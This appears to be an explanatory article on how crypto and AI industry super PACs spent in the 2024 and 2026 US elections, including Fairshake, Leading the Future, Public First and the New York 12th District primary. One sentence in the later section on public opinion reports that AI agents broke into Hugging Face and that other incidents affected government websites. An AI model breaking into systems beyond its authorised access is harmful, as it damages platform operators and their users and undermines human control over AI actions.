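# Why technology and crypto election spending backfired in the 2026 US midterms

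## How industries pay for US elections, and what crypto achieved in 2024

Cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence companies, along with their investors and executives, were among the largest outside spenders in the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White (2026) put the total at $250 million and found that in the races where the money could have made a difference, most of it backed candidates who lost. White is a technology researcher and writer who runs Tech Influence Watch, a public tracker that supplied many of the totals reported in the press. Both industries wanted to help choose the lawmakers who would write the rules for their products, though AI companies disagreed among themselves about how strict those rules should be. Their confidence in election spending came largely from 2024, when crypto groups spent more than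 $130 million on congressional races and gained a reputation for ending political careers.

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 seats in the Senate. Republicans were defending majorities in both chambers. Control of a chamber matters to a regulated industry because the majority party chairs the committees that draft bills and largely decides which bills come to a vote.

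Most candidates have to win a primary, in which voters usually choose one party's nominee some months before November, and then a general election against the other nominees. Many seats lean so heavily to one party that the primary in effect picks the member of Congress. Independent forecasters rate these seats "safe" or "likely" for that party, and a race is competitive if it has neither rating. This matters when judging any political spender, because a group that supports the favourite in a safe seat will nearly always end up on the winning side, whether or not its money made a difference.

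### How company money reaches voters

Federal law forbids companies to give their own money to candidates. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces this law. According to its *Who can and can't contribute*, a company may instead set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations from people such as its executives and shareholders and passes them on. A PAC of this kind can usually give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, and an individual can give up to $3,500, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so even a wealthy supporter can give a candidate's campaign at most $7,000.

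Super PACs exist because the courts treated spending differently from giving. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent election spending by companies and unions, but left limits on contributions to candidates in place. An appeals court then reasoned that the law also cannot cap donations to a group that only spends independently. The Congressional Research Service's *Political Campaign Contributions and Congress* traces super PACs to that second ruling. A super PAC may take unlimited sums, including directly from a company's treasury. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists only a few kinds of prohibited donor, such as foreign nationals and federal contractors.

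In return, a super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its money goes to independent expenditures, mostly advertising, which the FEC page *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines as spending that expressly calls for the election or defeat of a named candidate. The candidate, the campaign and the party must have no part in it, even by suggestion. Candidates generally prefer the capped donations, which they control, but super PAC spending can be far larger. White's tracker for the earlier cycle, Follow the Crypto's *Ohio Senate election*, lists $71,400 in more direct support from crypto companies and individuals for Bernie Moreno, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Ohio in 2024. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, gave $3,300 of it. One crypto super PAC spent $40,134,927 on Moreno's behalf, more than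 500 times the $71,400 total.

The public can follow this money fairly closely. Once a PAC's independent spending on a race reaches $10,000, it must report the spending to the FEC within 48 hours of the advertisement's appearance. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Each report gives the payee, the amount, the purpose and the candidate the PAC is supporting or opposing, and someone at the committee certifies under penalty of perjury that the spending was independent. Super PACs also name their donors in regular filings. These records let White and others total the spending race by race.

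Some political donors can still stay hidden. Nonprofits organised as "social welfare" groups under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may do some political spending without naming their donors, which critics call dark money. In *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, White (2026) gives the example of the Cedar Innovation Foundation, founded in early 2023, which shares a spokesman with the largest crypto super PAC and reportedly has Coinbase among its backers. White therefore treats the visible total as a minimum. The Intercept (2024) remarked, though, that the industry did much of its 2024 spending in the open. A group that wants politicians to know what it can do has good reason to spend openly.

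The system had loosened further by the 2026 vote. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that political parties may spend unlimited amounts on behalf of their candidates, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). The FEC had been unable to enforce much since about May 2025. By October 2026 it had only two members, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from early December that vacancies had kept the commissioners from meeting on possible violations for 19 months, the longest such stretch in half a century. Committees kept filing reports, but the FEC could do little about complaints that a super PAC had coordinated with a campaign.

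### The Fairshake model

Crypto companies saw regulation under President Joe Biden as hostile, and several members of Congress wanted it to be stricter. The industry responded with the Fairshake network, which consists of the super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024) named Coinbase, the crypto company Ripple Labs and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the network's funders.

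Estimates of what crypto raised for the 2024 elections range from $197 million for the industry, in The Intercept, to $260 million for Fairshake, in Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*. Either sum is far more than other single interests raised. Astral Codex Ten puts AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, at $87 million in the same cycle, and the next largest group, from real estate, at about $20 million. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes the New Yorker writer Charles Duhigg as saying that crypto accounted for almost half of all corporate donations to PACs.

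The crypto groups spent at least $133 million of this money on federal races. In *Issue 70* of the newsletter Citation Needed, White counted 68 races in 35 states, with $70.9 million supporting Republicans and $48.3 million supporting Democrats. The second-largest sum in any race, more than $10 million, supported Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan. Spreading money across both parties gave the industry allies whichever party won and let Fairshake present itself as nonpartisan.

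A fund that size can influence members of Congress even before it is spent, because any of them can imagine facing $10 million of advertising in their own race. Early in 2024, Fairshake spent that much against Representative Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. It then spent $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in New York and $1.4 million against Representative Cori Bush in Missouri. All three lost. Astral Codex Ten describes Porter as a critic of crypto, but White judges that none of the three had been particularly outspoken about it and that Fairshake most likely chose them as a warning to everyone else. A person familiar with Fairshake more or less confirmed this to Duhigg, saying "if you are anti we will tear you apart," as quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror*.

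It is much less clear that crypto's money defeated Bowman, Bush and Porter. White estimates that crypto accounted for only about a fifth of the spending against Bowman and Bush. Porter came third, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that nobody can prove she would have done better without the spending against her. This uncertainty hardly weakened the warning to other politicians, as long as they found it plausible that the money had defeated the three candidates.

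Voters who saw the advertisements would seldom have learned who was paying for them or why. Those against Porter focused on an accusation that she mistreated her staff, since very few people choose a senator based on crypto policy. The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics* observed that the advertisements against all three Democrats didn't mention blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, and that the three super PACs' names don't refer to the industry. But Fairshake also tried to turn crypto owners against Porter, according to Axios' *How Fairshake has shaken out so far* (2024). That looks like a separate appeal to a small group that might care about crypto policy, alongside the general campaign.

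Most of the races on Fairshake's list were less dramatic. The PACs put fairly small sums behind candidates who were going to win anyway, which rewarded allies and kept the PACs' win rate high. White calls this approach "back the winners". The Republicans Jim Justice of West Virginia and John Curtis of Utah received support in Senate races that news organisations called moments after the polls closed.

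The PACs also avoided a race they would probably have lost. In 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the industry's best-known opponent, faced John Deaton, a Republican running on an openly pro-crypto platform. Fairshake spent nothing on the race. A separate super PAC, funded mostly by donors who also gave to Fairshake and its affiliates, spent $2.1 million supporting Deaton, so Warren's easy win did not count as a loss in Fairshake's figures.

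### Ohio, and the 91% win rate

Ohio's Senate race was the only close contest on which the industry took a large risk. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic incumbent, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and favoured stronger crypto regulation to protect consumers. His opponent, Moreno, was a car dealer who had founded a blockchain company in 2018. According to Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024), Defend American Jobs made almost all of its $40.1 million in purchases between 13 August and 12 September, spending more than $1 million a day. The group reported all of its spending as support for Moreno rather than opposition to Brown. Common Dreams (2024) called the contest the most expensive Senate race in the state's history.

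Brown lost narrowly, and Fairshake immediately took credit, saying "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Bloomberg reported in October that Moreno had erased a six-point deficit since the advertising began, and White, a critic of the industry, accepts that the crypto money may have made the difference in such a close race. But the timing is weak evidence by itself, because many other groups were advertising in Ohio over the same weeks and Donald Trump carried the state on the same ballot. Moreno might well have closed the gap anyway. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026, against an even larger crypto campaign.

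Fairshake later claimed that its side had won 91% of the races it spent in during 2024, and offered this as proof of what voters wanted. It gave a nearly identical figure after 2026. A week after the 2024 election, White counted 58 wins for all the crypto super PACs, with two races still uncalled, or about 88% of those decided. Fairshake's figure is therefore roughly right, but a win rate is a seriously flawed measure of influence because it gives a senator from a safe state the same weight as Moreno.

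Many of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, were already likely to win. Forecasts gave 32 of the 39, or 82%, at least a 75% chance of winning. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, adds that 27 of the 39 had at least a 90% chance, and that 32 were incumbents. On those odds, the 32 favourites alone should have produced at least about 28 wins without any help. Fairshake's spending list was different, so these figures do not apply to it exactly, but both groups seem to have chosen candidates in the same way.

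The crypto PACs had more mixed results in closer contests. Besides their spending in Ohio and Michigan, they backed three sitting members of Congress who lost, spending $2.3 million on Yadira Caraveo, a Democratic ally in Colorado, $1.5 million on the Republican Lori Chavez-DeRemer in Oregon and $1 million on the Republican Mike Garcia in California.

### What the industry gained

In 2025 Congress enacted the GENIUS Act, which sets federal rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Companies that issue or trade them had wanted legal clarity. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* noted that several allies Fairshake had helped elect sat on the committees that drafted the law. Crypto super PACs also spent $1.67 million supporting Randy Fine and over half a million dollars supporting Jimmy Patronis, Republicans who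 won special elections in Florida that year and voted for the act.

It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the super PACs' spending. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, though some crypto executives gave separately to Trump, who was friendly to the industry and won. The House had also passed a pro-crypto bill with votes from both parties in May 2024, six months before the election. That might mean that the industry already had plenty of support, or that members had noticed what happened to Porter in March. The gains were incomplete. The CLARITY Act, a wider bill on how crypto markets should work, was still stuck in the Senate in early 2026, and by removing Brown the industry had helped make Warren the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee.

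Politicians and their advisers mostly drew the lesson that Fairshake intended. Armstrong had said on a panel in 2023 that "money moves the needle", as Fortune (2024) reported, and after the election he said more bluntly that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Opponents of the industry didn't really dispute this. Adam Green, co-founder of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which works to elect anti-corruption candidates, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the 2024 spending had "a chilling effect on political leaders". He also thought that crypto had succeeded by being "the only player on the block". No group of comparable size was spending against the industry, and few voters had reason to know it was involved.

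Fairshake kept the threat alive by carrying $64 million over from the 2024 cycle and raising another $129 million by early 2026. By then its example had also attracted the AI industry. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, publicly backed a new super PAC network called Leading the Future. The network hoped to match Fairshake's success and had hired Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, to help run it, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

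## August 2025 to June 2026: AI companies adopt the model, and the primaries test it

Leading the Future launched publicly on 25 August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) also lists the technology investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The network promised in its launch press release to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who were not (quoted in Piper, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, 2026).

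The donations took a while to appear in public records. By the end of 2025 the network had reported raising $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The firm and its founders added $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Duong (2026), a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, puts the Brockmans' donations at $25 million. These donors supplied nearly all of the $75.1 million that the super PAC had reported raising by the end of March. The Brockmans' disclosed donations were personal, although press reports often describe the network as OpenAI's.

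The network itself announced a much larger total of more than $140 million for all its affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The difference probably consists of unpaid pledges and donations to the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not name its donors.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure. Its affiliate Think Big spends on Democratic primaries and American Mission on Republican ones. Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, leads the network with Zac Moffatt. Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* notes that American Mission and Fairshake's affiliate Defend American Jobs share strategists and backers, and that they supported the same candidate in all 15 races where both spent. Meta funded its own super PACs but focused on state politics. One of them spent more than $1.2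 million on state-level primaries in Texas, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Within months, former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded a network called Public First to counter Leading the Future and support candidates who wanted stronger AI safeguards. The nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. It is tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

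Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disclosed that it gave Public First Action $20 million on 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and mentioned no limit on election spending. Many readers would have taken it for campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) opened by reporting that the company would spend it to back candidates.

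By July, a spokesman for the group had told CNBC that it could use Anthropic's money only for educating the public. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million donation on 21 July, it said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. It is hard to judge how much this condition mattered, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can reserve more of its other money for elections, and outsiders cannot see who gave most of that other money. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

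Some of Anthropic's staff gave separately. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, donated $1 million to the Public First network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

### The dispute over state laws

Both networks say they favour some regulation, and both want to protect children online. They disagree mainly about preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wants a single national framework and warns that companies cannot easily follow different rules in each state. Public First opposes overriding state laws unless Congress first enacts strong safeguards.

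Even on preemption, the two sides are closer than the campaign advertising suggests. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto denied that Leading the Future was against state laws, and Carson accepted that preemption would be natural if Congress produced a comprehensive federal approach. Congress had not produced one, and Republicans had tried several times to override state AI laws and failed. If Congress overrides those laws before agreeing on a replacement, AI companies could operate under very few rules for years. If it leaves them in place, legislatures in states such as New York and California will in practice set the rules, and a state legislator who writes a strict one becomes important to the whole industry.

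### Texas and North Carolina

Leading the Future backed three Republican House candidates in the year's first primaries, held in Texas and North Carolina in early March, and all three won. The network spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann and $750,000 on Chris Gober, both in Texas, and about $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the seats as Republican enough to almost guarantee three new allies in Congress, though Buckhout lost in November. The money probably did not decide all three primaries, since Steinmann, for example, also had Trump's endorsement.

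Public First spent $1.6 million in North Carolina supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, who won renomination by just over 1,000 votes. The margin was small enough that the spending could well have decided the race, but so could many other factors.

Three of Public First's candidates in Texas faced runoffs on 26 May. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker based on public filings, records that the network spent $1.49 million to support Carlos De La Cruz, about $700,000 for Alex Mealer and $400,000 for Colin Allred. All three won, as did Tom Sell, a Republican on whom Leading the Future had spent $579,000. Allred's ten-point win over Representative Julie Johnson was the closest of the four. Protect Progress had spent almost $1 million supporting Johnson early in the 2024 cycle, according to The Texas Tribune.

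The crypto industry's most expensive contest in Texas was a Democratic primary in Houston between Christian Menefee and Al Green, a veteran congressman and crypto sceptic. The industry's PACs spent $6.4 million supporting Menefee and opposing Green, and Menefee won. Similar wins had made Fairshake's reputation in 2024, but Duong adds that many observers had thought Menefee very likely to win from the start.

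### Illinois

Both industries did much worse in Illinois on 17 March, two weeks after the first Texas vote. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reported that they had mostly lost in the state's elections, where several open seats had produced competitive races.

Fairshake's main target was Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who was running to replace Dick Durbin, a retiring senator and critic of crypto. The network spent $10.3 million trying to defeat her, about as much as it had spent against Porter two years earlier. Stratton beat her main rivals, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly, who had each voted for at least one bill that the industry liked.

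In the 7th District, Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported legislation to regulate crypto and AI. At least four other political groups also spent against Ford or for his opponents, but he won.

White calculated in *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective* that $12.8 million of the industry's $14.2 million in the state had gone to these two defeats. The rest went towards outcomes that were already likely. The PACs supported Melissa Bean, who was leading in the polls, and Nikki Budzinski, an incumbent. They also spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, who had been polling third and finished with 12% of the vote.

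Leading the Future had mixed results that night. It had also backed Bean, but Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, and Jackson lost. Brown describes the race as a clash between the AI networks, with Jobs and Democracy PAC spending about $1 million against Jackson. But the PAC may not have spent that money. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that the PAC amended its filings on 7 March and reduced every item to zero. If so, Jackson lost without any serious opposition from Public First.

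As in 2024, the advertisements mostly avoided the subjects their sponsors cared about. They promised resistance to Trump, and Think Big reminded voters that Jackson and Bean had voted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Some Democrats objected to this more than they would have to an open argument about technology. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee complained to Brown that companies were presenting their candidates "as fearless progressives". The sponsors themselves became a campaign issue, which had hardly happened to Fairshake in 2024.

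White thought at the time that the PACs might have picked strong opponents, so the losses did not necessarily mean that voters were punishing the industries. The super PACs could also afford the losses, because the $14.2 million was less than 6% of what they still had available.

### New York's 12th District

The 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary on 23 June was likely to decide who would represent it. Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the candidates to replace him included Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

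Leading the Future made Bores its main target. It objected mostly to the bill's earlier, stricter form. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future then supported the final law but continued to oppose Bores. Its continued opposition makes more sense if the network meant to warn other politicians, as Fairshake did in 2024. In WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), White pointed out before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI legislation.

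In an early advertisement, the network attacked Bores on AI policy, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Think Big also ran advertisements linking Bores to Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. The charge was awkward because the network's donors included a Palantir co-founder. Bores says he left Palantir because of concerns about that work (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

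Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by mid-February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First was entering the race with $450,000 to support him. Most of the money came much later. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $3 million by the end of May and $10.8 million by 22 June, the day before the vote. Think Big roughly doubled its spending over the same three weeks, from $4.1 million to $8.1 million.

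Published totals for the race differ by several million dollars, mainly because they cover different groups:

- Sledge's figure of $21.3 million includes only the Leading the Future and Public First networks.
- WYSU gives more than $23 million for groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and more than $29 million for all AI and technology groups.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against. Citation Needed's more exact figures, $19,218,299 and $8,155,892, add up to $27.4 million.

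About half of the $6 million gap between the lowest of these totals and $27.4 million comes from You Can Push Back, the super PAC of Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, which spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. Another group, Dream NYC, had spent $581,549 on the same side by early June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and may account for some of the rest. WYSU's $23 million probably includes a few smaller groups with ties to Anthropic but leaves out Larsen's. The published figures for spending against Bores are all close to $8 million, so nearly all the uncertainty is about spending in his favor. On Citation Needed's figures, his supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

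Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, finished a distant third. But Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had spent about $8 million, but the winner also wanted to regulate AI.

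Bores argued that the industry had tried to make politicians afraid and had instead found out how many people were willing to resist. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also noticed that the network did not celebrate the result. Asked about it, Vlasto said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who favoured a national framework.

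Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought Public First had also fallen short. He told Rogelberg that the group had wanted to claim it had elected a prominent champion of AI regulation, but could not.

Calvin's account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Bores only entered the race in October 2025, and new candidates often start in single digits and rise as voters learn who they are. He also had $19 million of supportive spending, which makes the effect of the attacks very hard to isolate. A Public First poll in March put him at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher, when the two networks had spent only $2.55 million between them. That would fit the idea that publicity about the attacks helped him early on. But Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that a poll from Leading the Future's side had found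 very different results, and both sponsors had a stake in what their polls showed.

It is also hard to show that Leading the Future's money defeated Bores. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor he had once worked for. Leading the Future spent less than that on the entire race.

The result at least weakened the idea that supporting AI regulation would end a political career. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won his state senate election. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had criticized AI super PACs in his campaign.

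### The races they won

Despite the results in Illinois and New York, most of the candidates backed by the two AI networks won their primaries. By 9 July, CNBC found, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won, two had yet to face voters and only Jackson had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, and an unusually large share of it, 42%, went to supporting or opposing Bores.

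Many of the other candidates were fairly safe choices. Kovacevich observed that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win, and several of the newcomers they backed had Trump's endorsement. On 19 May, all five candidates with AI money behind them won. They included Andy Barr, who had Trump's support and won Kentucky's Republican Senate nomination by 64% to 28%, and Val Hoyle, a Democratic incumbent in Oregon who won 78%. Bob Brooks, a Pennsylvania firefighter supported by $263,000 in spending from Public First, faced a harder contest, winning a four-way Democratic primary with 42%.

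Still, a few hundred thousand dollars may earn some goodwill from a future member of Congress even if it changes no votes. The networks could also avoid fighting each other. Both supported Kevin Hern, a strong favourite for the Senate in Oklahoma, spending about $1 million between them by early June.

Crypto did better over the whole primary season than it did in Illinois. White counts $48.5 million in crypto spending on competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million, or 64%, backed winners. Those winners included Barr, Menefee, Barry Moore in Alabama's Republican Senate primary, and the Democrats Adrian Boafo in Maryland and Jasmine Clark in Georgia. The races involving Stratton and Ford accounted for more than 70% of the unsuccessful spending, and the industry spent another $2.1 million trying unsuccessfully to stop Oliver Gilbert, a Democrat in Florida.

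Some of these winners had other powerful support. Crypto and AI groups together spent $13.7 million on Moore, who also had Trump's endorsement. Steny Hoyer, the retiring congressman Boafo hoped to succeed, backed him, and AIPAC's super PAC was also spending heavily for him, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). The $30.8 million was spent on the winning side in contests that were in some doubt, but because of this other support, it probably overstates the industry's effect on the results.

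As in 2024, the PACs' record also depended on the races they stayed out of. In New York's 10th District, Representative Dan Goldman had received more than $150,000 in support from Protect Progress in 2024 and had voted for the CLARITY Act. Duong thought Fairshake looked ready to defend Goldman in 2026 against Brad Lander, a critic of crypto. Fairshake and its affiliates stayed out, and Goldman lost.

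## July to October 2026: public opinion hardens and the largest AI super PAC pulls back

At the end of June, Leading the Future still had $31.5 million after moving another $20 million to its Democratic and Republican affiliates. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* suggested its biggest spending might lie ahead. But by 26 October the network had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, mostly in seats its candidates were almost certain to win. Over the same months, AI became a more awkward subject for candidates, and news came out that two of the network's best-known donors had backed away from it.

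### What voters thought of AI

By July, according to WYSU, Americans were increasingly uneasy about what AI would do to jobs, energy bills and society. Much of the anger concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers used to train and run AI models. In the spring, the political consultancy Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen among voters' priorities faster than any other issue it tracked. AI still ranked below many other issues, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, which reported the finding.

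In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), its politics reporter Matt Sledge called the past year's change in opinion on AI and data centres "just so startling". The piece cites a Gallup poll on Americans' opposition to data centres in their own area. But people often oppose large building projects near their homes, so such a poll doesn't measure how many would vote against a candidate over AI.

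Concern about AI safety also grew. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents affected government websites. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, argue that these incidents and the backlash to them were foreseeable and made the network's position on preemption untenable. Arguing against state AI laws is harder soon after news reports of AI systems hacking.

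Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes the industry, commissioned the poll that bore most directly on election money. Democratic organisers founded the group, and technology workers support it. Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters for it in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, which all had close Senate races. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was backing that candidate. A quarter said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stand against AI companies and data-centre construction (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*). Charles Blaettler, the group's political director, said AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC".

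These figures probably overstate the danger to candidates, because the survey's sponsor was campaigning against AI money and the survey covered only three states. Reports also differ on what the pollster asked. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes a candidate who has received a super PAC's support, while Landymore describes one who accepted its donation. Voters may well judge a candidate who takes a donation more harshly than one who merely benefits from advertising.

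A bigger problem with the poll is that its question mentioned the super PAC's involvement, which few voters would otherwise have known about because the ads mostly avoided AI. The poll is therefore stronger evidence that opponents could attack a candidate over AI money than that the money was already losing candidates votes. In July, Axios still judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

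### Candidates and unwanted help

A super PAC spends independently, so a candidate who dislikes its help can only object publicly. Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon came close to doing so in May, shortly before her primary, but quickly changed her mind.

Leading the Future had endorsed Hoyle and two other House Democrats, and its affiliate Think Big had disclosed spending $292,419 on advertisements for her. When Transformer asked about the endorsement, Hoyle replied that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". Her spokesman, Edward Walrod, said she had not sought the endorsement and had learned of it only when the PAC announced it. She had taken a similar position the year before, when she attacked an attempt, supported by Leading the Future, to override state AI laws as a "Big Tech backroom deal".

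Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment. Hoyle soon sent a new statement, which was revised several more times. The final version said that the network had endorsed her because it was building a broader coalition around AI regulation, and that she did not believe in ignoring the industry. Walrod now said that Hoyle had filled in a questionnaire from Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, before the endorsement, and that, as far as the office knew, the PAC had spent nothing on her. He may not have realised that Think Big was part of the same network.

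The timing suggests that the network objected to Hoyle's first statement, but nobody involved has said so. She may have decided that she had nothing to gain by insulting a group with tens of millions of dollars to spend. Either way, she seems to have worried about offending the industry as well as voters. Her primary is also poor evidence that the support hurt her, because she was the strong favourite and won easily.

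Other candidates had similar trouble. Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois state House, told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want support from a PAC funded by Meta. In New York's 12th District, Jack Schlossberg advertised that he had taken no AI PAC money, although Ron Conway, a Leading the Future donor, had given to his campaign. Public First wants stricter rules, but opponents still attacked two candidates it supported over its help: Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat. Some voters evidently objected to AI companies' money whatever policy came with it, or at least the candidates' opponents thought so.

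Transformer contrasts this with 2024, when candidates could accept Fairshake's support with little criticism because few voters cared about crypto. Activists were also working to make AI money harder to accept. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, whose stated priority is to make the Leading the Future network toxic, asks politicians to pledge to reject it. The campaign lists a coalition of more than 50 groups.

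By the autumn some candidates saw an advantage in attacking the industry. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI. In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge noticed candidates in several races competing to seem more supportive of AI regulation.

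### The donors back away

Leading the Future's money problems had begun earlier. It had said Brockman and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026, but they never gave the second half. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more, but this became public only when The New York Times reported it on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The missing $25 million was probably among the unpaid pledges in the network's announced total.

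OpenAI's own employees seem to have had more to do with this decision than voters did. Many of them saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In his June message to them, Brockman said he felt "terrible" that the network had become such a distraction for people at the company. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had tried to separate itself from the network in a blog post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which stated that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) also credits the staff with the reversal. Brockman sent his message before the autumn polls and the general-election campaign, so neither can have caused the decision.

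In October, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said that Conway regretted giving money to the network. Hashim and Irwin then reported from the latest filings that Leading the Future had received no new donations between July and September.

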